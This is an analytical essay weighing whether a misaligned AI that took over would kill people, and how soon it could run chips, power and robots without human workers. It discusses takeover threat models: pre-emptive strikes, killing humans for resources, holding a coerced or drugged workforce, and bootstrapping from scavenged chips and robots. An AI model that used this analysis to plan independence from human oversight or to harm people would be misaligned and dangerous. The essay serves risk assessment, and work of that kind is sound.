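Another LessWrong commenter argues that an AI would never have a reason to kill people in self-defence, even after it stopped depending on them. Until it has machinery that works without people, killing them would cut off its electricity, and once it has nanotechnology, they couldn't hurt it even with nuclear weapons. The AI might still want their atoms, but human bodies are such a tiny part of the solar system that even a slight use for living people, perhaps as a source of data or for trade with aliens, would be worth more. The commenter thinks extinction is still possible, for example through a war between several AIs.

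The dilemma works only if the AI becomes independent and invulnerable at the same time. With nanotechnology it more or less would, since the machines that freed it from the power grid would also be too small and too numerous to bomb. Without nanotechnology, it could become independent years before it became invulnerable. Ajeya Cotra, in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, calls an AI self-sufficient if it could keep going and growing even if every human died. An AI with its own mines, robots and chip factories might meet that definition while people could still destroy its factories with missiles. During those years, killing people would no longer be suicidal for the AI, and people would still be a threat to it.

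Without nanotechnology, an AI would be slower and easier to attack. That might make people safer in some ways, but the AI's vulnerability would also give it a motive to strike first that an invulnerable AI would lack. The AI might have better options, such as disarming or governing people, and a first strike that left some missiles intact could lead to its destruction. Still, we can't rule out that an AI relying on ordinary industry would kill in self-defence.

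Nate Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that even a secure AI might see people as dangerous, because people who have just built one superintelligence could build another, and the second could be a real rival. He thinks killing everybody would be easier than watching them all closely enough to catch every attempt, especially when they would be trying to evade the monitoring. A commenter replied that an AI that powerful could assign several superintelligent guards to every living person, and that the guards would use few resources compared with what it takes to keep the person alive. The commenter's view seems more plausible for a superintelligence that already runs a large industry, but Soares has the better case for an AI that has only just become self-sufficient and has few robots to spare.

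### What it would cost to spare people

Soares's main argument is that an AI that is indifferent to people, and can use more resources for whatever it wants, will take the resources people live on, even if they pose no threat to it. He told the podcast Clearer Thinking that "we tend to die as a side effect" in that case. He estimates from memory that burning a square metre of plants and animals yields about ten times the energy that sunlight delivers to a square metre in a day. The Sun contains far more energy. If the AI surrounded the Sun with collectors to capture its light, known as a Dyson sphere, the Earth would freeze whether or not the AI had any interest in the people on it.

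If Soares's figure for living matter is right, burning it would give an AI only as much energy as ten days of sunshine, and only once. He argues that an AI could use even this to start expanding through space slightly earlier, and so reach galaxies that would otherwise move out of range.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied to Soares that this was the wrong way to decide the matter. He guessed that killing people would increase an AI's resources by between a trillionth and a billionth. An AI that spared them would lose more from delay, because rapid industrial growth could ruin the climate and the AI would have to slow down to keep people alive. He guessed that it would lose about a month. He argued that when the stakes are this small, even a very weak preference about whether people live or die would outweigh the resources. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100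 a year, and most societies would spend more than that on many things they barely care about, including the proper treatment of fictional characters.

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky argues that an AI would not spare Earth just because doing so would take few resources. Leaving a gap in a Dyson sphere for the Earth's sunlight would mean giving up about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's energy. He compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, who has a fortune of $170 billion, for $77.18, which Arnault would refuse. The comparison does show that the small size of the sacrifice is not enough reason to expect an AI to make it. It is less persuasive as a guide to how an AI would behave, because Arnault would spend $77 on someone he cared about even slightly, and people would not be random strangers to an AI they had created. Christiano thinks there are many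 ways a mind could come to care slightly about the civilisation that made it, and that nobody understands how AIs form preferences well enough to rule them all out.

The disagreement is mostly about whether a misaligned AI would care about people at all. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, estimates about an 85% chance that it would have at least a small motivation to keep people alive. The AI might want this for its own sake, or expect aliens or other powerful beings to reward it. A commenter on the notes would go no higher than 10 to 15%, reasoning that developers who had managed to make an AI care about real people would probably have avoided a takeover. Soares similarly thinks that getting an AI to care a tiny bit is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem. He also warns that an AI that did care about something roughly human might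 replace people with a version it preferred.

There is little evidence for either number. The higher one seems easier to defend in one respect, since training that fails to produce the intended goals need not make an AI completely indifferent to people. But it could also produce preferences that are bad for people, such as caring about humans in a way that no human would welcome.

A slight preference for sparing people might also not be enough. Greenblatt describes an AI so impatient that even a month's delay matters to it, and several AIs in an industrial race where any that slowed down would fall behind. Christiano thinks this kind of conflict is the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. An AI that grows a few days faster than its rivals can end up with a much larger share of everything, even though civilisation as a whole gains almost nothing from the extra speed. He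 adds that a weak AI might kill many people while taking over, either to carry out threats it had made or because it had no gentler way to make itself safe.

Greenblatt guesses that, if misaligned AIs take over, there is about a 25% chance of literal extinction, and that about half of all living people die on average. He calls his notes low-effort and the topic very speculative. He attributes about 15 percentage points of the extinction risk to industrial expansion, and the rest to the takeover itself and to AIs that actively want people dead. There could also be an existential catastrophe without extinction. For example, an AI with a slight preference for human survival might keep people in a shelter while its industry boiled the oceans.

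Soares doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage. That is more plausible if the AI has machines that double in number every hour than if it depends on mines and chip factories. If nanotechnology is impossible, a long contest among AIs and people becomes more likely, and both Christiano and Greenblatt think weaker AIs have more reason to kill during a takeover. The Dyson sphere would also matter less, at least for a long time, because an AI still struggling to build enough power stations would have more immediate reasons to kill people or to keep them at work.

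## What would an AI have to automate to run without people?

Under the test Cotra set out in January 2026, AIs are self-sufficient if they could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely after everyone died. The test applies to the AIs and their machinery together, including the chips they run on, the industries that make and power those chips, and the robots that build and repair it all.

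AIs could have all the necessary skills and still fail the test. For example, people might still build and repair power plants even though AIs could do the work with robots. If those people died, the AIs would know how to maintain the grid but might not be able to build enough robots before the power failed, though Cotra allows that they might find a creative solution. She accepts a definition that depends on deployment as well as ability because she expects companies to automate each stage of AI production soon after AIs can handle it. Before full automation, she expects a confusing period when many robots are at work but nobody is sure how replaceable the last few human workers are, and an AI that wanted to do without those workers would probably be unsure too.

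### From quartz to robots

Globaia's map of AI's physical supply chain shows 109 stages, linked by 213 dependencies. At 32 of the stages, one company, country or site controls most of the world's supply.

One of the best-known bottlenecks in chipmaking is high-purity quartz. Most chips begin as a large crystal of silicon, which manufacturers grow from a melt and slice into wafers. The silicon comes from common rock, but the crucible that holds the melt must be made of exceptionally pure quartz, or it would contaminate the crystal. According to Goodin (2026), in *Quartz (High-Purity and Industrial Cultured Crystal)*, a US Geological Survey summary, two companies produced high-purity quartz in the United States in 2025, both around Spruce Pine, North Carolina. They crush, wash and sort the rock, then treat it with chemicals and heat, and at least one ships its product overseas for further processing.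 Tom's Hardware's *Chinese quartz approved for semiconductor equipment and DRAM manufacturing* reports that the only other source of quartz good enough for these crucibles is a Russian firm with a modest output. The crucibles last only 300 to 400 hours, or about two weeks, according to the investment newsletter Konvoy.

Spruce Pine would matter less to an AI than to chip companies, which have to care about price. Goodin writes that high-purity quartz has no economic substitute in most uses, but also that quartz crystals grown in a factory can replace it. Manufacturers seldom use these crystals because they cost about $200 a kilogram, while even the most expensive high-purity quartz costs about $12. An AI with plenty of energy and robots could accept the higher price. It would still need raw quartz to grow the crystals, and most of that comes from Brazil and Madagascar.

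Other companies make the silicon. According to Schnebele's *Silicon* (2026), five American plants produced silicon metal or a silicon-iron alloy in 2025, and three companies produced the ultra-pure form used in chips and solar panels. Chips, cables and motors need many other materials, and USGS's *Mineral Commodity Summaries 2026* (2026) has separate chapters on copper, gallium, germanium, helium and the rare earths. Each of these materials has its own mines or wells and its own refineries. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who debated Cotra in Asterisk, points out that if a material comes from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine to do whatever the machines there can't.

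The wafers go to a chip factory, or fab, where lithography machines print circuit patterns on them with light. The most advanced chips need machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. ASML depends on parts from two German companies, Carl Zeiss SMT and Trumpf. *The Machine Behind AI*, an online analysis of the supply chain, says nobody else can make those parts and rates both companies as riskier points of failure than the chip-makers. It also warns that some of the industry's backups aren't real backups. Three companies make the fast memory that AI chips use, but all three depend on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC for packaging.

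A new chip factory, or fab, costs $20 billion to $40 billion, according to *The Silicon Leash*, a blog essay which argues that even a superintelligence could not design a way to do without the chip industry. Most of that money buys equipment, and Lee expects that machines already do most of the routine work inside a fab. People are there largely because the machines sometimes need fixing, and thousands of workers in Taiwan have specific knowledge, such as which settings stop a particular machine from causing a particular fault. So an AI would have to take over the least routine work, and counting the people in the building would understate how hard that is.

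People install the finished chips in data centres, replace failed parts, and keep the cooling and power working. People are also still constructing the buildings. *The Machine Behind AI* says the largest technology companies plan to spend $725 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026. Saville (2026) traces the parts of a data centre back to computer-controlled machine tools, which cut metal into precise shapes, and finds a growing shortage of people to operate these tools.

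Electricity would be the most urgent need, and supplying it also takes people. Power stations need operators and fuel, and someone has to repair the lines that storms bring down. Lee gives similar examples from communications, such as climbing poles to replace fibre-optic cables and moving through crawl spaces to connect them. This work is hard to automate with fixed machines because each job is in a different, awkward place.

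Transport connects all these steps. Self-driving trucks could do much of the driving, but Lee expects people to go on unloading them, just as people carry boxes of parts to robots bolted to a factory floor. He thinks companies will usually automate 95% to 99% of a job and hire someone for the rest. That would be a very good result for a company, but an AI in a world without people would have no one to hire, and even the remaining 1% could stop the whole production line.

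The robots that do this work come from the same supply chain, since they need motors, sensors, batteries and chips. As Cotra understands it, manufacturers now make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, but she agrees that these are not very useful yet. Lee worries about robots that work for a week and then have to go back to the factory because an elbow motor has worn out. Robots that broke down this often would need many other robots to repair them.

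In *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI*, Yamakawa (2024) tried to list everything an AI would need to survive in the physical world and arrived at 21 technologies. He compiled the list partly by asking ChatGPT, and asked several language models to rate how difficult each technology would be. The ratings suggested that complete self-sustainability could take more than a century, but the opinions of 2024 chatbots are very weak evidence. The list is more useful because it separates the abilities to repair a machine, supply its spare parts and build another one.

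### Running, replacing and growing

An AI could maintain its existing machines long before it could replace them, and it could replace them before it could increase their number. Cotra describes all three tasks, but her definition combines them.

Keeping machines running takes repairs and spare parts. In *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth*, Turyshev (2026) analyzes this problem for space settlements, which would be cut off from Earth's factories much as an AI would be cut off from human workers. A settlement with 20 identical machines, each of which fails about once in 30 years, needs eight spares to have a better than 99% chance of getting through five years without deliveries. If the settlers can repair a broken machine in about five weeks, they need only one spare. Robots that are good at repairs could therefore make a small stock of parts last a long time, at least until age or a shared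 defect causes many machines to fail together.

Repairs eventually stop being enough, and then the AI needs new machines. Turyshev uses a simple equation for this:

change in stock per year = P − δK

K is the number of working machines, P is the number of new ones added each year, and δ (delta) is the fraction that permanently wears out each year. To keep the number of machines steady, P must equal δK. To make it grow by a fraction γ (gamma) each year, P must equal (δ + γ)K. If P is fixed, growth stops once the number of machines reaches P/δ, because all the new machines then replace old ones. In one of Turyshev's cases, wear lengthens the time to equip a settlement from 9 years to about 13 if 3,000 tonnes of equipment arrive each year. If only 1,000 tonnes arrive, the settlement never reaches its target.

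Suppose an AI has ten million chips, that each lasts exactly six years, and that their ages are evenly spread from new to nearly six. If chip-making stops, the AI loses about 1.7 million chips a year (ten million divided by six). It has one million left after 5.4 years and none after six. If it needs a million chips to run the mines, fabs and robots that make new ones, chip-making has to restart within 5.4 years. In practice it would have to restart well before then, because the AI would be rebuilding a complicated industry with less computing power every year.

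The result in this example depends on how chips fail. If they fail at random, with an average life of six years, some last much longer than others and the AI still has a million after nearly 14 years. An AI that could manage with 100,000 would gain about another 14 years, compared with about six months if all chips had the same fixed lifetime. Real chips probably fail in both ways. The present stock is also younger than the example assumes, because companies have been buying more chips every year, so it would shrink more slowly at first and faster later.

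The six-year chip lifetime is the midpoint of AI Impacts' uncertain estimate of five to seven years. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, says GPUs reportedly last for decades. If every chip lasted 20 years, the fall to one million would take 18 years instead of 5.4. The kinds of AI chips now in data centres haven't existed for anything like 20 years, so experience with them can't yet show whether they would last that long. Companies also retire working chips when newer ones do more for the same electricity, so the age at which they replace a chip may be a poor guide to when it would have failed. An AI with no way to buy new chips would keep the old ones, and could run them cooler and more gently.

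It could also do more with the chips it had. Cotra suggests AIs could at first increase their numbers by making their code more efficient or by training smaller models to do the same work. If each copy needed half as much computing power, the AI could lose half its chips without losing any copies. But she expects these improvements to run out eventually, after which more copies would require more hardware.

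Growing over the long run is harder still. Cotra's AIs would have to find new sources of energy and raw materials as old ones ran short, cope with heat and pollution from their own industry, and prepare for dangers such as geomagnetic storms. This would eventually take science far beyond what people know. But an AI would not need all these abilities when it killed everyone. If it could replace its machines as fast as they wore out, it could take as long as it liked to work out how to grow. Cotra's definition therefore requires more than an AI would need to survive without people for a very long time.

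### The parts an industry can't make

Growth could be very fast in some parts of the supply chain. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers a robot that earns twice its cost each year. If the owners spent the income on more robots, the number of robots could double within months. But they could only buy more robots if somebody could supply all the parts.

Engineers who design self-copying factories for space measure an industry's closure, the share of its own parts and materials that it can make. How much closure a machine needs depends on what it starts with. *Self Replicating Lunar Factory* (1982), from a NASA study, describes a row of robots that are finished except for a fuse. The first robot plugs a fuse into its neighbour, which starts to work. In a sense the first robot has reproduced, but almost all of the difficult work went into making the robots and fuses beforehand.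 At the other extreme, the study describes a machine that could copy itself from a cloud of raw atoms.

Real designs fall in between, and they usually import the parts that are hardest to make. *Entropy, Symmetry, and the Difficulty of Self-Replication* (2022) calls these parts "vitamins" and gives computers and lasers as examples. Vitamins weigh little, so it seems sensible to send them from Earth and make the heavy structural parts on site. In *Autonomous Restructuring of Asteroids into Rotating Space Stations* (2023), one probe carries enough vitamins for 3,000 robots. The robots make the other 95% to 99% of each new robot from asteroid material.

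The 3,000 is a hard limit. If one robot copies itself and all the copies do the same, they use up the vitamins during the twelfth doubling. Growth stops within a year if they double every month, or within a fortnight if they double every day, but the total is the same. After that, the robots can get vitamins only by salvaging them from broken robots, and their numbers fall as the vitamins wear out. Similarly, Turyshev notes that a factory that makes 99% of its own mass may still depend completely on the electronics, seals and catalysts in the last 1%.

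Chips would probably be the last parts an AI could make without people. *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016) models a robotic industry on the Moon that starts with as little as 12 tonnes of equipment and becomes independent in about 20 years. It begins with crude machines, adds plastics and better metals, and imports chips until a late stage, when it builds its own lithography machines. Metzger and colleagues say that making nearly all of the industry's parts on the Moon is vastly easier than making all of them, because making chips takes heavy, high-tech equipment that would use up much of the industry's resources. But they also find that the industry can't import chips forever. If it grows exponentially, so does the number of chips it has to import, and within a few decades even such tiny parts cost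 too much to launch.

These studies treat weight as the main problem because launching things to the Moon is expensive. An AI on Earth would have an easier task in one way, because it could start with the fabs, mines and power stations that already exist. It wouldn't have to fit its industry into anything like the 100-ton "seed" that Freitas (1981) proposed for the Moon. According to the NASA study, a fully automated national industry would in effect be a self-replicating system. But if an automated country imported its lithography machines, its AI would have a fixed stock of them and would still need whoever made the replacements.

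### A chip, a solar panel and a robot

If an AI had to take over all of this before it could survive alone, it would need years of visible work and a great deal of human help. Byrnes thinks it could start with much less. In the discussion of his essay *Foom & Doom 1*, about how suddenly superintelligence might arrive, he imagined that everyone on Earth had suddenly died, leaving an AI as clever as von Neumann running on one chip, with a solar panel and two robots it could control remotely. The AI could run another copy of itself each time the robots found another chip and panel, and it could do more physical work as they built more robots from scrap.

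The AI would have plenty of hardware to scavenge. Byrnes expected it to find usable chips in every house on the street and hundreds of millions more in big data centres. Solar panels can last 30 years. He also thought the robots could be quite crude, since students have built fingerless ones for $20,000 that can vacuum, make coffee and cook a meal when a person controls them. It would take a long time for the AI to run a chip industry, but with people gone, nobody would be putting it under time pressure.

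Byrnes's opponent replied that chips, panels and robots all depend on modern industry and would stop working within weeks or months without it. The opponent added that the power grid would collapse within days, leaving the AI without the electricity to build anything. Byrnes answered that he had included the solar panel for this reason. Many household panels do shut down when the grid fails, but he thought a good electrical engineer could get round that with car batteries and other common parts, so his AI could too. The opponent had missed the assumption that the AI didn't rely on the grid, and agreed that under that assumption the AI could rebuild its supply chains slowly and painfully.

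The two still disagreed about how much computing power an AI needs. Byrnes assumes that an AI as capable as a person could run on about one chip. His opponent expects the first such AIs to need much more, as today's best systems do. An AI that needed thousands of chips with fast connections between them would also need a building, cooling and far more electricity than a few rooftop panels supply, so it would depend on something much more like a working grid.

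The robots would also wear out and need replacing. One critic of this kind of plan suspects that robots made from salvaged car parts would be clumsier and less reliable than the robots that built them, so each generation would be worse than the last until the process died out. That seems quite likely if the AI starts with only two robots, because one accident could end the process. It is much less likely if the AI has thousands of factory-made robots in different places, and Byrnes did say that a real AI would have many starting points.

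Even if the scavenging works, the very large supply of chips in houses and data centres would only let the AI grow for a while. It would still have to make its own before they wear out. Byrnes argues that a minimal chip industry could be far simpler than today's, which is designed to make chips cheaply. Instead of using EUV machines, the AI could draw the circuits with electron beams. Electron-beam machines can draw finer patterns, and he thinks they are much easier to build, but they are so slow that the AI might need millions of them in warehouses a square kilometre in size. This is a reasonable answer to the claim that nothing could replace EUV, but it leaves out the other steps in making a chip, and building millions of machines would itself require a large industry.

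Byrnes's scenario shows that an AI might survive with far less than today's supply chain if it is small, clever and alone. But an AI that could safely wait until it had its own chip factories would have little reason to start this way.

### How many people it needs now

The supply chain could pass through many stages with fewer and fewer workers before it needs no people at all. In Asterisk, Cotra guessed that sustaining the current AI population takes tens of millions of people. Lee agreed, but neither had counted. Cotra would like someone to map the whole chain, work out how many people could die today without affecting the AIs, and track how that number changes.

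The answer depends on how much of the supply chain is included. Clara Collier found it hard to separate the chips and energy that serve AI from the rest of the economy. Miners need trucks, truck factories need steel, and everybody needs food. But an AI might be willing to let most of its copies stop running, and it would then need fewer people to keep the rest going than support all the AIs today.

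Cotra asked Lee about a future in which millions of robots do most of the physical work but thousands of people still handle the awkward tasks. The people would need no special training, because they would wear cameras and earpieces and an AI would tell them what to do. Cotra thought the number of people needed might fall that low before it reached zero. Lee disagreed because the awkward tasks are spread over the whole world. A worker in Chile can't also crawl under a house in Ohio, so even a small share of the work would require far more than a few thousand people. Lee could not say whether the total would be millions, tens of millions or more.

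The number of workers an AI needs matters most for the plan in which it kills most people and keeps a workforce alive with a drug. If it needs tens of millions, it could hardly choose them all in advance, and it would have to look after roughly the population of a large country. If it needs a few thousand, it might find enough volunteers or hold enough captives in a handful of places. Their skills would matter less too, since an AI that can talk an untrained person through a repair can replace anyone who refuses. Cotra says that once an AI needs so few workers, a small number of willing or coerced people would become very important in takeover scenarios. An AI could reach this point while still failing her test for self-sufficiency, and she thinks weaker milestones like this will matter more directly to policymakers than full self-sufficiency.

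## How soon could the AI supply chain run itself?

Cotra thinks it more likely than not that AIs will be able to survive and multiply without people within ten years. Lee, who debated her in Asterisk in 2026, gives this less than a 10% chance within twenty years. His median guess is fifty years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10 to 20%.

Cotra and Lee are closer on AI itself than on these numbers. Cotra pointed out that Lee had already written that he wouldn't be surprised if AIs had the necessary intelligence within ten years. Lee doubts that they would have enough good robot bodies to use it with, because in his reporting on self-driving cars and delivery robots, progress has always taken longer than people expected.

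Cotra's forecast also allows for AIs to stop needing people without relying on humanoid robots. She can imagine superintelligent AIs directing laboratory work until they had small, partly biological machines that copy themselves, and she finds it hard to give this a very low probability. If such machines are impossible, her forecast should be somewhat lower. She gave no separate number for robots alone, but the difference may be small because she said her forecast comes from expecting companies to automate physical and software work in parallel.

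### Brains or bodies

Cotra and Lee agree that today's humanoid robots aren't very useful. Cotra thinks the main reason is bad software, while Lee puts more weight on bad bodies. This matters a great deal for timing, because a robot maker could send better software to every existing robot as an update, but would have to design a better body and then build millions of copies.

The history of remote control supports Cotra. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, points out that people have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and have since used remotely controlled machines to build underwater structures and perform surgery. Amputees farm and weld with a split hook, which has two rigid fingers worked by a cable and no sense of touch. If a person can do skilled work with such a crude hand, a clever enough AI probably could too.

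Some robots already work without a human operator. Binder says that current systems can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with ordinary cameras and simple grippers. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) reports that robots from the company Physical Intelligence do high-precision tasks with simple grippers. These examples show that software can make up for simple hardware, but they don't show that the robots could do such work all day in a factory.

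Lee answers that dancing is fairly easy for a robot, but picking something up without crushing it takes exactly the right amount of force. According to Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that we don't have sensors that could record what people feel when they handle things, so developers can't collect the data needed to train a robot to do the same. This is a serious problem for robots that learn by imitating people, but it would matter less if robots could rely on other senses. Collier mentioned the usual reply that a self-driving car's camera can't do everything an eye does, but the car also has lidar and radar. A robot hand might combine pressure sensors with infrared in the same way.

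A 2026 trade fair in Shanghai provides a little evidence for that reply. City News Service's *Robots, No Longer Just Dancing Gimmicks, Penetrate Factory Floors* describes one machine that inserted optical modules of the kind data centres use, and another that plugged memory cards and cooling fans into running servers. A trade-fair demonstration doesn't prove much, but Flexiv, the company behind the memory-card machine, already has that system working in a Shanghai factory. These jobs are delicate and part of the AI supply chain. But Flexiv sells robot arms, and Lee has always expected specialised machines to do well.

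Lee also accepts that cheap, reliable robots could do most tasks even with bad hands, perhaps after someone fitted the world's machines with bigger knobs. So bad hands alone seem unlikely to delay robots for fifty years, and the argument for a long delay depends more on whether robots can be cheap and reliable.

### What humanoid robots do at work

Nobody knows exactly how many humanoid robots there are. For 2025, TechNode's *China's AgiBot leads global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, Omdia says* (2026) gives the research firm Omdia's estimate of about 13,000, while CGTN (2026) gives about 18,000 from IDC. For the first half of 2026, the counts in ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) range from 19,100 to more than 30,000, and the highest covers only Chinese companies. Companies also disagree about what counts as a humanoid robot. El Diario Web's *Se triplicaron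 los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026) reports that the manufacturer Unitree objects when its rival Agibot includes robots on wheels.

Still, the research firms agree that shipments of humanoid robots at least tripled in a year. Counterpoint Research expects more than 50,000 to ship in 2026, according to The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (2026).

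Most of these robots don't make anything. In Counterpoint's figures, reported by El Diario Web, about 34% went into entertainment, 27% into research and producing training data, and 19% into guiding people in public places. Only 12.8% went into manufacturing, or roughly 2,800 robots worldwide in six months, and 4.9% into logistics. WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026) cites a different firm, Smart Analytics Global, which found that industrial and commercial uses made up more than 70% of shipments. The two sets of figures could be consistent, because "commercial" may include entertainment and guide robots, and everything on Counterpoint's list except research and data also adds up to about 70%.

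The humanoid robots now in factories are slow. Jacobs reports in *These humanoid robots can only work half as fast as humans* that UBTech, a leading Chinese manufacturer, puts its Walker S2 at 30 to 50% of a human worker's productivity. A person also has to change the robot's hands when it switches tasks. UBTech has no reason to understate its own robot's performance, so its figure is probably more trustworthy than most claims about humanoids.

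At a factory that makes wheel bearings, humanoid robots take 35 to 40 seconds to load a part and a skilled worker takes about 15, according to City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In*. A fixed robot arm can do it in as little as 10 seconds, so motors can move fast enough. The factory uses humanoids because it often switches between products, and fixed arms don't adapt easily. City News Service expects that humanoids won't be able to do wiring, welding, painting or polishing in car factories for at least another eight years.

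BMW ran one of the longer trials, in South Carolina. Centrum.cz's *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi* reports that a robot loaded 90,000 metal parts over eleven months, at about one every 50 seconds. It did only this task, in an area BMW prepared for it, while the people nearby moved between jobs and dealt with anything unexpected. Carmakers have not yet published evidence that humanoids on their production lines pay for themselves.

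Some companies plan to use more robots, but not on the scale an AI would need. Reuters' *Humanoid to deploy up to 2,000 robots at Schaeffler plants* (2026) describes a plan to put 1,000 to 2,000 robots in a German supplier's factories by 2032, starting with moving boxes. Even if perfect software for controlling robots arrived tomorrow, it would have perhaps 100,000 humanoids to control, while Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people sustain AI today.

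### Working for years

Lee's favourite cautionary example is Starship, a company whose sidewalk robots deliver lunches. The robots are boxes on wheels that travel at four miles an hour. When Lee saw them at a university six years before the debate, they worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to spread everywhere. The company has grown a lot, but its robots still aren't everywhere. He doesn't know exactly why, but he suspects that making them more reliable took a lot of engineering, that people had to maintain them, and that profits were thin.

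He worries that this problem will be worse for humanoid robots. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days, while a human body can work for decades.

Binder is much more optimistic about cost. He calculates that a $30,000 robot could pay for itself in six weeks if it worked around the clock and replaced a worker who costs $30 an hour. The arithmetic is right, since six weeks is about 1,000 hours, but it assumes the robot keeps up with a person and hardly ever stops. If it worked at 40% of a person's speed and its elbow failed every week, as in Lee's example, it would earn about $2,000 between repairs, and each repair would have to cost much less than that.

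Durability matters more than speed here. A robot that worked at 40% of human speed for 20 hours a day would do as much as a person in an eight-hour shift. BMW's robot ran for about 1,250 hours in eleven months, which is less than four hours a day. The group of about a dozen at the bearing factory ran for around 1,000 hours in a year and produced 60,000 parts. That is one part per minute of running time, so the 1,000 hours are probably the total for the whole group. These were trials, and the companies may have chosen short hours for reasons other than breakdowns. But nobody seems to have shown that a humanoid can work long shifts for years.

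Lee gives a 10 to 20% chance of "never", partly because machines made of steel and plastic may be unable to do what bodies do, such as heal a cut finger. He notes that we have planes but are nowhere near building a bird that lands on a branch. Daniel Kokotajlo, who founded the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used the same comparison to argue the opposite in a 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez. He said planes still can't repair themselves as birds can, but they don't have to match birds at everything. Kokotajlo is right that a useful robot needn't copy a human body. However, planes can do without healing because people repair them, and an AI alone in the world would need other robots to do the repairs.

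### The last 1%

Even a durable robot might be able to do only most of a job. Lee compares this to Waymo, the self-driving taxi company. Ten years ago its software handled about 99% of situations correctly, but predicting when it would reach 99.99% turned out to be very hard.

The bearing factory's robots succeed a little over 98% of the time. If one in fifty attempts fails and each attempt takes 40 seconds, a robot needs help about every half hour. At 99.99%, it would need help about once every four or five days of continuous work. A factory with people can tolerate the lower success rate because someone can pick up the bearing. An AI without people would need a second robot that could handle the problems the first one couldn't.

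Cotra expects general-purpose robots to solve this. She compares physical work to mental work, where programmers first automated arithmetic and chess with specialised methods. Systems trained on a very broad range of material then learned to code, converse and write essays at around the same time. If robots follow the same path, nobody will have to automate the last few tasks one at a time. There is little evidence of this in factories yet. Centrum.cz reports that a different part, or even a part in a different position, can slow a humanoid down or stop it. But language models were also unreliable at most things shortly before they became good at many of them.

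Binder also argues that if people still had to do one task in twenty, workers whose other tasks had been automated could switch to the remaining ones, so production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. He expects that by then we would probably know how to automate the rest.

That is a good reply to people who think the last few tasks would prevent fast economic growth. It doesn't help an AI that wants to kill everyone, because an economy 20 times larger in which people do one task in twenty would still stop if they died. It might even need more people than before. Lee's last 1% could therefore have little effect on growth for years while keeping AI dependent on people.

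### What chip workers know

The unwritten knowledge of chip engineers may be one of the hardest things to replace. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories.

Cotra gives two reasons why AIs might do better. Companies could train AIs on this knowledge in advance, because automating expert technicians' work would be profitable. AIs might also become so good at learning that they could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and then improve by trial and error.

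Lee wasn't sure how profitable it would be to replace the staff who remain in a largely automated factory, since this would save their salaries without necessarily making the machines run faster. Collier and Cotra replied that more profit would come from building more factories. AI companies want more chips than TSMC can make, and companies trying to build chip factories in America have struggled to find people with the right training. Lee agreed that more factories would be profitable, but wondered whether the knowledge required was what made them so hard to build.

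If Lee is right about that, it helps Cotra's case, because the harder it is to move this knowledge to a new country, the more a company would pay for an AI that had it. Collier pointed out that the incentive is weaker for the thousands of suppliers further up the chain, and for them Cotra again relies on general-purpose robots.

Trial and error already works for simple skills. When the robots first arrived at the bearing factory, they couldn't hold the parts steadily, and they needed about 15,000 practice grasps to learn. At 40 seconds per grasp, one robot practicing continuously could do that in a week. But the robots also needed data from the real production line, because oil on the floor, changing light and people walking past caused failures that hadn't occurred in the laboratory. A chip factory would have many more unexpected conditions like these, and a mistake there could cost far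 more than a dropped bearing.

Neither Cotra nor Lee had a figure for how automated TSMC's factories are, and Lee said he doesn't know the industry well enough to hold a strong view. This gap is one of the weakest points in both forecasts, because so much depends on chips.

### How fast robots could multiply

Once someone has a robot that can do everything a person can, Lee thinks it would take another 10 to 20 years to get from that prototype to between 100 million and a billion cheap, repairable ones. Simple arithmetic gives a similar answer. Going from 10,000 robots a year to 100 million is a 10,000-fold increase:

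number of doublings = log₂(100,000,000 / 10,000) ≈ 13.3

Output would reach 100 million a year in about 13 years if it doubled once a year, and in under seven if it doubled twice a year. Starting from the 50,000 that Counterpoint expects in 2026, it would need only 11 doublings, and would get there in 2037 at the slower rate or 2032 at the faster one.

There is some evidence for both rates. Denain and Rivière, of the research group Epoch AI, find that humanoid production doubled about every six months from 2022 to 2025. They consider this trend unreliable because it started from almost nothing and because most buyers want robots for research or publicity. Industry forecasts imply slower growth. Omdia forecasts nearly 2.6 million robots a year by 2035, according to Gizmochina's *Chinese robot company AGIBOT took 39% of the global humanoid market* (2026), and Smart Analytics Global expects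 half a million by 2030. Both forecasts imply a doubling about every 16 months. If that rate continued beyond the forecasts, production would reach 100 million a year in the early 2040s.

Even the latest of these dates falls within Lee's twenty years, so he can't be relying only on slow production. He must also expect the robots to remain unable to do the work, or production to stop growing once demand for dancing robots is met.

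Kokotajlo thinks a superintelligence could speed up production by converting car factories, as governments did in wartime. Cars and robots use similar parts, so a company with a superintelligent AI could buy car plants and have them make construction robots, mining robots and machine tools as well as humanoids. At first, millions of people would do the work, with an AI directing them by phone.

Denain and Rivière's figures suggest that factory buildings would not be much of an obstacle. Ford converted a plant in Kentucky to electric cars in 8 to 10 months, and new factories in China can go up in 6 to 9. Denain and Rivière also estimate that a humanoid robot factory would produce about as many robots per square foot as a car factory produces cars.

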